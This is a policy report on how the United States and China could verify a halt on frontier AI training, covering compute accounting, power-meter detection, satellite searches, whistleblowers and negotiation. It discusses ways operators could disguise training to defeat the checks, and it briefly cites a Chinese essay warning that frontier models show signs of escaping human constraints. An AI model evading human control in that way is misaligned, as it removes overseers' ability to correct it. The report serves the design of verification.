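The simplest checks need no new technology. Inspectors visit a site, count the chips, compare the serial numbers with the register and install cameras so that nobody can remove hardware unseen. If some racks are supposed to be off, inspectors can seal them and check that they draw no power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that governments could start such inspections immediately. Barnett and colleagues rate the technical readiness of periodic inspections and permanent monitoring as high.

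A site that is allowed to keep running existing models is harder to check, because it could use the same chips to train a new one. One answer is compute accounting, in which the operator logs every job and the chips and hours it used. Inspectors then check that the log is accurate and that any unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned training run. The limit in the MIRI draft is 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of that size takes about 700,000 chip-hours.

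| Site | Chip-hours in 30 days | Share needed for a banned run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 7.2 million | 10% |
| 100,000 H100s | 72 million | 1% |
| Colossus 2 (1.1 million H100-equivalents) | 790 million | 0.09% |

Inspectors at Colossus 2 would have to account for more than 99.9% of the computing, because a banned training run could use less than 0.1% of it. An operator who spread the run over a year would need an even smaller share.

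To test the log, inspectors could re-run a random sample of the work on a cluster that both governments trust. If 1% of the entries were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% were false, the sample would have to be ten times as large. Comparing the re-run with the log is the difficult part, because the same calculation can give slightly different results each time, and a cheat could design fake code and data to pass. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting such fakes among the problems that still need research.

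Inspectors also need to know that the operator did not invent the log afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a time-stamped hash of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. It does not contain the data, but it changes if the data changes. Inspectors could later require the operator to show that the declared jobs match the recorded traffic.

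Engineers have begun to build such systems on a small scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which uses network taps and re-runs work on one rack of H200s. Lucid Computing operates a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its findings, including failures. Both companies stand to gain if the technology succeeds, and their tests are much smaller than a large site, which has thousands of racks.

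A cruder method is to restrict the data links. In a large training run, the chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas chips running a chatbot send out only text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, one full set of updates in 16-bit numbers is about 1.3 terabytes. A link of one megabyte a second can carry the text of thousands of conversations at once but would take more than two weeks to send those updates.

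This method protects secrets well because inspectors never see any code. But developers can compress the updates or exchange them less often. A group of 128 H100s could also reach 10²⁴ FLOP on its own in about seven months, so inspectors would need smaller groups or additional checks.

### Telling inference from training

Inspectors could also look for training by measuring a site's electricity use with a meter that the operator does not control. In training, thousands of chips calculate at the same moment, pause to exchange results and start again, about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Inference lacks this rhythm because users' requests arrive irregularly.

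In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on.

Fitting a probe to every chip would be an enormous job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulations to test a single power meter for a whole site. A meter that took at least two readings a second caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, and raised a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods.

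Operators can try to disguise training, but the best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested still failed in at least 87% of cases over a day of observation. In small-scale tests, it also made training need roughly two to four times as much computation. A day may be too long, however, because a site with 100,000 H100s could finish a banned run in seven hours, or in 14 to 26 hours with the disguise.

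If 1% of five-minute periods triggered a false alarm, every site would have about three a day. The day-long test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so across 300 sites it would produce one every three or four days. Inspectors could cope with that number if they had the right to follow up each alarm at once.

The site meter has worked only on simulated data, which is the main weakness of this evidence. It also detects training by its regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle can set it off. Reinforcement learning may be harder to recognise because the model spends much of that training producing answers, which is inference.

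Chips also report their own power use and temperature. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to detect training. Their method's accuracy averaged 98% across twenty ways of disguising training but fell to 43% against the hardest. A dishonest operator could also fake the readings, since they pass through software the operator controls.

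### Protecting company and state secrets

Instruments that show what a data centre is doing can also be used to spy on it. Researchers have used such physical measurements to work out the design and weights of neural networks and to recover users' text. A meter that takes two readings a second reveals far less than a probe that takes ten million, so the meter is preferable wherever it is accurate enough. The equipment could also keep its measurements inside the building and release only a result, such as "no training found".

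Both governments would have to trust the verification equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes simple, single-purpose devices and a data centre, checked by both sides, that can analyse confidential material. It also advises states to keep AI chips away from sensitive sites where possible.

Checks built into the chips could be the most precise and require the fewest visits, but they are also the furthest from use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. It cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment, or about 5 to 8 years in all. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a separate guard processor that engineers could add to existing chips, and thought one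 version could be ready and tested in under two years.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, seals and cameras | Chips are present, and off if they should be | Usable now |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Groups are not training together | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Network records and re-run samples | The declared work is what the chips did | Small pilots |
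| Power probe on a chip | Training, inference or other work | Tested on one H200 |
| Power meter for a whole site | Probable training | Simulations only |
| Checks built into new chips | Detailed record of use | About 5 to 8 years to wide use |

### Finding undeclared data centres

A large data centre is hard to build in secret. Its substation, power lines and waste heat are visible from above, and construction leaves a record of permits and orders. Outsiders can use these clues to estimate a site's computing capacity, as Cottier and Bye did for Huawei's campus at Horinger. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses a similar approach to put Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, at 237 megawatts and about 199,000 H100-equivalents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellites as one independent check among several. Satellites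 also have the advantage of not needing the observed country's permission.

Data centres become harder to identify in satellite images below around 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an automatic classifier of satellite images that found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Cooling explains much of the difference. Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large chillers normally found on much bigger buildings. A thousand H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

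A hidden site could avoid the electricity grid by running its own generators, but the fuel would leave a trail. Ten thousand H100s draw 7 megawatts, and a diesel generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so the chips would burn about 42,000 litres a day. That is about one large tank truck, and cooling and other equipment could double it. Observers would probably notice a tanker arriving every day at a building with no obvious need for fuel. A smaller site would need far fewer deliveries:

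| H100s | Outward signs | Diesel for the chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers | One truck a day | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Chillers like a hospital's | One truck every ten days | 29 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | One truck every three months | 10 months |

Satellites alone therefore cannot enforce the MIRI limit, since a site too small for them to recognise could break it within a month. A higher limit would be much easier to check. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach. But a higher limit leaves less margin as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given model falls threefold a year, a project that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 1,100 in two years. Several small sites might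 also train one model together over a network.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may do better than researchers with public data, but how much better is secret. Electricity records could narrow the search, but state-owned companies run China's grid, so foreign inspectors would depend on the government they were checking. Inspectors who found a site might still not know who was using it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal this.

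Scher and Thiergart therefore expect tracking chips to work better than looking for the buildings that house them. Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to named owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it is very high, close to the capacity of Colossus 2. Inspectors at chip factories could at least keep the number from growing, so the search for existing chips would be largely a one-time task. China would have to let foreign inspectors into the plants that make Huawei's chips.

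### Checking on research

Research is harder to observe than training because many new ideas need little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had made about half of those advances with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep the equivalent of 16 H100s without monitoring.

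Inspectors could look for the results of secret research instead. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a secret group would want time on a big cluster to test its discovery. Reviewers who examine the training code at declared sites might recognise a method that nobody had published before the halt. This would not work if the group also had a hidden data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

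The other approach is to watch the researchers, of whom only thousands or tens of thousands matter. Scher speculates that a legal ban would cut total effort on frontier research to 1% to 10% of its earlier level. Inspectors could interview the leading researchers, perhaps with an official from their own country present. Whistleblowers could report secret projects for a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

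Whistleblowers are more useful against large projects because more people could report them. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is over 99% with 500 participants and 18% with 20. But people who run secret projects choose loyal participants, tell them little and threaten those who talk, which makes reports less likely. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme from the 1970s, and Western governments grasped its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

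Interviews would miss research done by AI. To catch it, software at declared sites could scan users' prompts and the models' answers and flag banned work. Many companies already scan for other forbidden uses, but they would have to prove to a foreign government that the scan covers everything. The scanning would also affect millions of people who have nothing to do with AI research.

Some of these measures restrict liberty far more than others. A confidential channel for whistleblowers intrudes on almost nobody. Scher's list of 28 methods also includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers, secured offices without personal phones, sting operations and lie detectors, although scientists have not established that lie detectors can screen people reliably. Thousands of people under no suspicion could have to answer questions from foreign officials. Scher warns that a government could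 use the same powers against dissidents or against research it dislikes.

He suggests safeguards such as search warrants from an international judge accepted by the host country, and automatic screening that passes only suspicious findings to a person. These would help, but an authoritarian government could still misuse its own list of researchers, whatever the treaty allowed. A sensible approach would start with whistleblower channels and the review of training code, and reserve searches and surveillance for cases with specific evidence.

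### What nuclear and chemical inspections can teach

Inspectors have used counts, seals and cameras at nuclear sites for decades. The United States has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The forum essay *Local detours on a narrow path* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects civilian nuclear sites in China, alongside Chinese authorities. China accepted those inspections voluntarily and chose which sites to offer, so they provide little evidence about whether it would allow inspections at sites it would prefer to keep closed.

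Other arms control tools would work fairly well for AI. American treaties with Moscow, from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010, forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors watched those of an American one in Utah. Inspectors could watch chip factories in a similar way.

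The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. The host can't refuse, but it may cover up sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with the treaty. That compromise would suit data centres. But no member has ever demanded such an inspection, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

In some ways, AI is harder to inspect than either kind of weapon. A trained model can be copied and carried out of a building on a disk, whereas plutonium is radioactive, cannot be copied and takes large plants to produce. A computation may also leave no trace once it is over. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month. A large cluster could complete many banned training runs in that time, so the largest sites would need the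 continuous monitoring that the MIRI draft calls for.

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a model for a numerical limit. The treaty also shows how doubts about verification can delay an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1974, but Washington doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test at its own test site, which helped settle the technical dispute, and the treaty took effect in 1990. Amodo wants a similar joint effort for AI.

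### Ready now, or years away?

Experts disagree about whether the methods for verifying a halt are ready. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that credible mechanisms exist, but concede that some are not ready for use. Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) say in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a late-November paper by Chinese and Western scholars, that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

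Much of the disagreement is about how much access inspectors would have. Scher and colleagues assume that inspectors work inside the data centres and that operators switch off whatever the inspectors can't verify. Harack and colleagues are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that small sites can train large models together, that algorithms improve fast, and that armies and intelligence agencies use the same technology for secret work. Baker and colleagues take a middle position. They think whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation, but expect states could get around the technical checks until engineers have made substantial progress.

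Governments could verify a crude halt now by sealing the largest training clusters, putting inspectors in the other big sites and shutting down anything that remained in doubt. Nobody has yet shown how to verify a halt that leaves the biggest data centres running for hundreds of millions of users. That would mean confirming, without exposing secrets, that not even a tiny share of the computing had gone into a new model.

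Neither version could rule out a hidden site with several thousand chips. That gap is tolerable for now, because even 10,000 H100s would need about four years to repeat Grok 4's training. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, the same site could match Grok 4 in about five months by late 2028. Delay would therefore make hidden sites more dangerous, though it would also give engineers time to improve their instruments. The two governments could start testing before they agree on a treaty. They could install power meters and network taps in one working data centre in each country and invite the other side's engineers to try to defeat them.

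## Negotiation between Washington and Beijing

Inspectors can verify a halt only if both governments first agree to one. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in May, September and November 2026 and discussed AI each time, but neither government has publicly proposed a limit on AI development. Each may prefer winning the race to having both sides stop, or each may be willing to halt but fear that the other would cheat, and these two problems need different remedies.

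### Penalties or assurance

Suppose each country can either halt or race. The table ranks the four possible outcomes for the United States, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), under two assumptions about what it wants. China's rankings would be the same with the two countries' roles swapped.

| Outcome | If the US most wants to win | If the US most wants both to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 3 | 4 |
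| Only the US races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Only the US halts | 1 | 1 |

If the United States most wants to win, it does better by racing whatever China does. With outcomes ranked from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), both countries race and get 2 each, although a joint halt would give each of them 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone don't help, because each side gains by breaking its own, so an agreement needs penalties. If the ranks stand for amounts of value, cheating on a joint halt gains 1, so the expected penalty must be more than 1. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty itself would have to be more than 2.

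No higher authority could punish either country, so the main penalty for cheating would be the other side resuming the race. With these numbers, that threat is enough to deter cheating if the two sides face the same choice repeatedly and give each round at least half as much weight as the one before. It fails if one side could cheat and win permanently before the other reacted.

If the United States most wants both countries to stop, it faces an assurance problem, in which its best choice depends on what it expects China to do. With these payoffs, it should halt if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to halt too. If halting while China continued were a disaster worth −5 instead of 1, the United States would need to be about 88% sure. Inspections would raise its confidence. They would also limit the damage from cheating, because a country that discovered a violation within a month could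 resume development before it fell far behind.

The problem a government faces depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks AI is, since winning the race is worth little to a country that then loses control of its AI. Suppose that, compared with a joint halt, victory is worth +1 and a loss of control −10. Racing alone is then worse than a joint halt if the chance of losing control is above one in eleven (about 9%). Two governments with the same ambitions could therefore want different outcomes because their advisers disagree about the risk.

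Trump's public statements suggest that he most wants to win. In September he refused to slow down and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's feature *Pacing The Frontier*. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, thinks American AI companies have the same preference: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running" (quoted in Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times).

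Supporters of a treaty usually describe an assurance problem. A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post argued that each country may refuse to regulate AI alone because it fears giving the other an advantage, and that a treaty would remove this fear. Martin's account of the American companies also fits an assurance problem better than the prisoner's dilemma he names, because in a prisoner's dilemma a company would keep racing even if it were certain its rival had stopped.

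The two governments' behaviour so far doesn't settle whether they would agree to a verified halt, because governments that distrust each other will race whether or not they would accept one. A serious offer of such a halt would be a better test.

### What a halt by the United States alone would give up

Estimates of the American lead range from about three to seven months. MIRI wrote in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

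A lag of this kind measures how long ago the best American model reached the score the best Chinese model has now. It usually covers only released models, so it misses any lead in the models companies keep for their own use. It also depends on the choice of tests. Qi cites a Stanford finding that the leading American and Chinese models are only 2.7% apart in performance, but that figure can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising. If top scores rose by 1% a month, a 2.7% gap would mean a lag of less than three months. On a test the models have nearly solved, the same gap could mean a much longer lag.

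The next table shows how long the United States could halt frontier AI development before China caught up. The last column is for the case where Chinese progress slows to half its present pace once American companies stop releasing better models.

| Estimated lag | China keeps its pace | China slows to half its pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka) | 3 months | 6 months |
| 6 months (MIRI) | 6 months | 12 months |
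| 7 months (Epoch AI) | 7 months | 14 months |

Chinese AI progress would probably slow somewhat if American development halted, because Chinese developers have trained on the outputs of American models and would have no new ones to copy. They would also need larger training runs to move ahead, and Huawei's campus at Horinger would take about six months just to repeat Grok 4's training.

If American companies alone halted for a short time, they could probably recover, because they would still have about seven times as much computing power as China when they resumed. A halt of a year or more would be much riskier. Automated AI research makes even a few months matter more. If AI has doubled the speed of research, a three-month lead contains as much progress as a six-month lead did before. A one-sided pause of two or three months therefore seems an acceptable risk as an opening move, but a longer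 halt would need China to take part.

### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. In May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in Beijing. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the talks that followed as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under the Trump administration. Fudan University's centre for AI governance in Shanghai (2026) welcomed the summit for moving AI into a more pragmatic framework and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

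Trump lowered expectations on the morning of his September summit with Xi in Washington. He wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spent part of the previous weekend's preparatory meetings working on a channel for AI incidents.

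The summit produced two written commitments on AI, which both governments published. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists them together as the seventh of eight items. The governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the American fact sheet.

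According to the White House, the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but the English version of the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. This difference could cause trouble later, because anyone drafting a limit on superintelligence in the usual sense would first have to make clear that it did not cover ordinary chatbots.

Neither text defines what counts as an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Governments can also use the channel to share only what companies have already noticed and reported, and OpenAI took days to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own models.

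The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. That day Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). He also said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" (Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026)). He gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum guardrails" and doesn't list them either.

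*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the official Chinese account of the meeting. It reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against the security risks of AI, so that the technology "always remains under human control", and that Trump asked for more cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account does not mention guardrails or a session of the new AI dialogue, although both governments had promised an exchange by November.

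Bessent also said on American television the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him first describing the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and later as covering only a "major military operation", which would leave out most of what an army does. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work, and according to Voice of America it appeared in no written statement after the talks.

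| Date | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| September | AI dialogue | Written by both governments |
| September | Channel for AI incidents | Written by both governments |
| September | Memorandum on military crisis communication, "as soon as possible" | Written in the Chinese list |
| 19 November | Joint guardrails | Trump's remark |
| 19 November | AI under human control | Xi's remark, in the Chinese account |
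| 20 November | Humans in military decisions | Bessent's remark |

None of these would limit the training of a model. The incident channel resembles the secure lines in the second of MIRI's six stages towards a halt, but neither government has offered that stage's confidential reports or advance notice of training runs. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up. These groups would at least give officials a place to discuss a halt if their leaders asked for one.

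### The American case against stopping

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium was impossible without losing the competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. His argument about China applies to a halt by the United States alone, and would be much weaker if China verifiably stopped too. His argument about self-regulation would remain, because someone who trusts companies to control the risks has little reason to want even a joint halt.

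Bessent wants AI companies to be accountable for what they build, and he pushed for the incident channel. But he also argues that American companies must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. This is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but a weaker one against a joint halt on training, which would also stop China from building better models that hackers could use. The models that people have already downloaded would still be available.

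Trump has gone further than either of them by treating victory as the goal. His talk of joint guardrails may mean his position has shifted somewhat since September, when he wanted to change nothing. This is weak evidence, because he rejected global rules on the same day.

### Containment or common danger

Chinese officials and state media reacted with hostility when American AI companies called for a slowdown in September. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the proposal "fearmongering" and said that confrontation would harm global AI governance. The experts in Qi's article argue that those who want to slow down and those who refuse a moratorium both aim to contain China and protect American dominance. These experts agree so completely that the article is better evidence of the official line than of the range of Chinese expert opinion.

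The charge has some basis. In his essay, Dario Amodei called for tighter chip controls on China along with a slowdown, and wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan to preserve the American lead. The charge fits a joint halt less well. An equal limit on training would restrict American companies most, because they would have to leave the most computing power unused. But it would also freeze existing models in place, including the best American ones, so China could ask for something in return.

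In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a different view. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but Chinese leaders who believed its warning would have reason to prefer a joint halt to winning the race. The bargaining problem would then be one of assurance, in which each side needs confidence that the other will also halt.

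After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi defined fairness between China and the United States as rejecting zero-sum games and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" (Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). Applied to AI, this general principle would count against both American chip controls and a secret Chinese project during a halt.

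### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreign users' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, published by AsiaOne. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

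Like the American rules, the draft would let domestic developers keep training larger models. Because many of the best Chinese models are open, the exemptions would also cover much of China's AI.

The controls could help with a halt mainly as an administrative starting point, by giving Chinese officials a list of sensitive technologies and a record of the companies that export them. But they might obstruct inspections. If showing a foreign inspector how a Chinese cluster works counted as exporting technology, the two governments would need to write an exemption into their agreement.

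### Whether chip controls help a deal

One argument for American chip controls is that China will accept limits on AI only if it needs something the United States can withhold. China is short of computing power, but its reaction to the H200 suggests that finished chips give Washington little leverage. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" as China tries to build its own chips, although he thinks it is many years behind. Beijing seems willing to accept a shortage now to avoid depending on Washington later.

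High-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment are probably stronger levers, because the lack of them holds Huawei back. Their value will fall as China learns to make its own. The United States could take back a concession on memory more easily than one on equipment. Factories use up memory as they build it into chips, so China would need new deliveries, which a supplier could stop. A lithography machine would help China make chips for years after an agreement collapsed, and it would weaken the bottleneck that a halt relies on.

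Washington can use its chip controls as leverage only if it is willing to trade them, and so far it has kept them out of the talks. The new Board of Trade deals with "non-sensitive goods", which appears to exclude AI, advanced chips and export controls from the negotiations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. The AI OVERWATCH Act could make a trade even harder by letting Congress block chip sales that a president had promised to China.

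The opposing argument is that the controls destroy the trust an agreement needs. The November rule on remote computing took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and analysts told CNA that the new curbs would test a fragile détente (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators expect Washington to keep tightening the controls and conclude that each new curb will push Chinese companies further towards self-sufficiency.

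The record only partly supports this argument. Four years of chip controls did not prevent the September agreements, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new rule, though disputes over chips and export controls remained (Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But those agreements required China to give up almost nothing. Letting foreign inspectors into its data centres would be a far larger concession, and Beijing has no reason to agree to it if it expects the controls to tighten regardless. Washington would have more leverage if it said in advance what China could do to have the controls eased. No such offer is public, and Washington did not ask China for any limit on AI in exchange for the looser policy on H200s in place since December 2025.

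### Possible trades

The most obvious trade is to ease export controls in return for inspections, and high-bandwidth memory may suit it best. The United States and its allies could let Huawei buy this memory in quarterly batches, and withhold the next batch if China refused an inspection. Inspectors would count the finished chips at the factory and follow them to declared sites. South Korea would have to agree, because its companies make most of this memory. The risk to the United States looks limited, since Huawei's output is about 4% of Nvidia's and would reach only 8% if the memory doubled it. But China would keep the chips it had already made if it left the agreement, so inspectors should gain access before the first large delivery.

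The two governments could also strike a bargain in which both accept the same training limit but their chip stocks stay unequal. The MIRI draft would cap training in both countries at 10²⁴ FLOP, which either country's largest sites could reach in hours. This would remove most of the American advantage in training, a substantial gain for China. The United States would keep its much larger capacity for running permitted models and would no longer have to fear a Chinese lead. China would find it much harder to accept a freeze on chip numbers at present levels, because that would make the American advantage permanent.

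The South China Morning Post article proposes a conditional treaty that would restrict development only when models came too close to causing global threats. A network of AI safety institutes, with China as a member, would decide when models had reached that point. Joint rules on computing power would replace the controls that Washington now imposes alone. The treaty might be easier to sign because it would require little of either side at first. But the institutes would have to recognise the danger in time, and both governments would have to accept a judgement that stopped their own companies. If AI were already speeding up its own development, there might be only months between the warning and the threat.

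The United States could instead move first, as Lifland and his colleagues want. A 60-day pause on large training runs would use up about two-thirds of a three-month lead, or less than a third of a seven-month one. Washington could announce the end date in advance and offer to extend the pause if China matched it and admitted inspectors to a few sites. If China refused, the United States would have lost two months but gained some evidence that China prefers to race. That evidence would be inconclusive, because Beijing might just doubt that the American pause was real.

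Any larger bargain would also have to survive a change of president. A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, while a president can usually abandon a less formal agreement. China would therefore have reason to ask for early benefits, and the United States for early inspections. Exchanging these in small steps would limit what either country could lose.

Officials could take some steps without a new law or a change to the chip controls. They could define which AI incidents each side must report, set a reporting deadline of a day or two, and notify each other of training runs above an agreed size. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

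## States that refuse to take part

If only the United States and China agreed to a halt, every other country could continue frontier AI development. Scher and colleagues expect that without worldwide enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. About 7 million H100-equivalents are probably already outside those two countries, and 100,000 of them, about 1.4%, could repeat Grok 4's training in nearly five months.

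People can move more easily than chips. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, who led an Amazon AI research lab in 2025 and said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. Paying 50 of them $20 million each would cost a government $1 billion a year, which several rich states could afford. In a post on countries that stay out, MIRI warns that companies in member states might also secretly fund research abroad. Firms in non-member countries could undercut competitors bound by the rules, and those competitors would then press their own governments to leave.

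### Benefits, chip denial and sanctions

MIRI argues that a coalition could contain countries that refuse to join if it controlled chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. It would first offer benefits for joining. Members could use the coalition's clusters for permitted work, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share the cost of monitoring. The United States and China would pay for much of the early monitoring, so small countries could join later at lower cost. Gulf states would probably also want a guaranteed supply of chips. Countries with few chips of their own would gain the most from access to shared clusters, but they are also the least dangerous to leave outside.

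As a next step, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have members refuse, by default, to sell non-members AI chips or the equipment to make them. Non-members could not get around this by renting members' chips, because inspectors would check what members' clusters were doing. The draft would also require permission to sell non-members any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or newer process. These include phone processors and many car chips, so the rule would put far more pressure on a country than losing AI chips alone, and ordinary people would bear much of it.

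MIRI expects the chips already in countries that refuse to join to wear out or become obsolete, but this would take too long to provide much protection. Suppose nine-tenths of the 7 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China were in countries that joined, leaving 700,000 in countries that refused. If a tenth of the chips still working failed each year, about 413,000 would remain after five years, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in five weeks if they were all in one place. Members would have far more chips, but this would not help because they would have stopped using them to advance AI. MIRI acknowledges that countries that already own many chips therefore have to join, and thinks most of them depend enough on trade with the United States or China to be persuaded.

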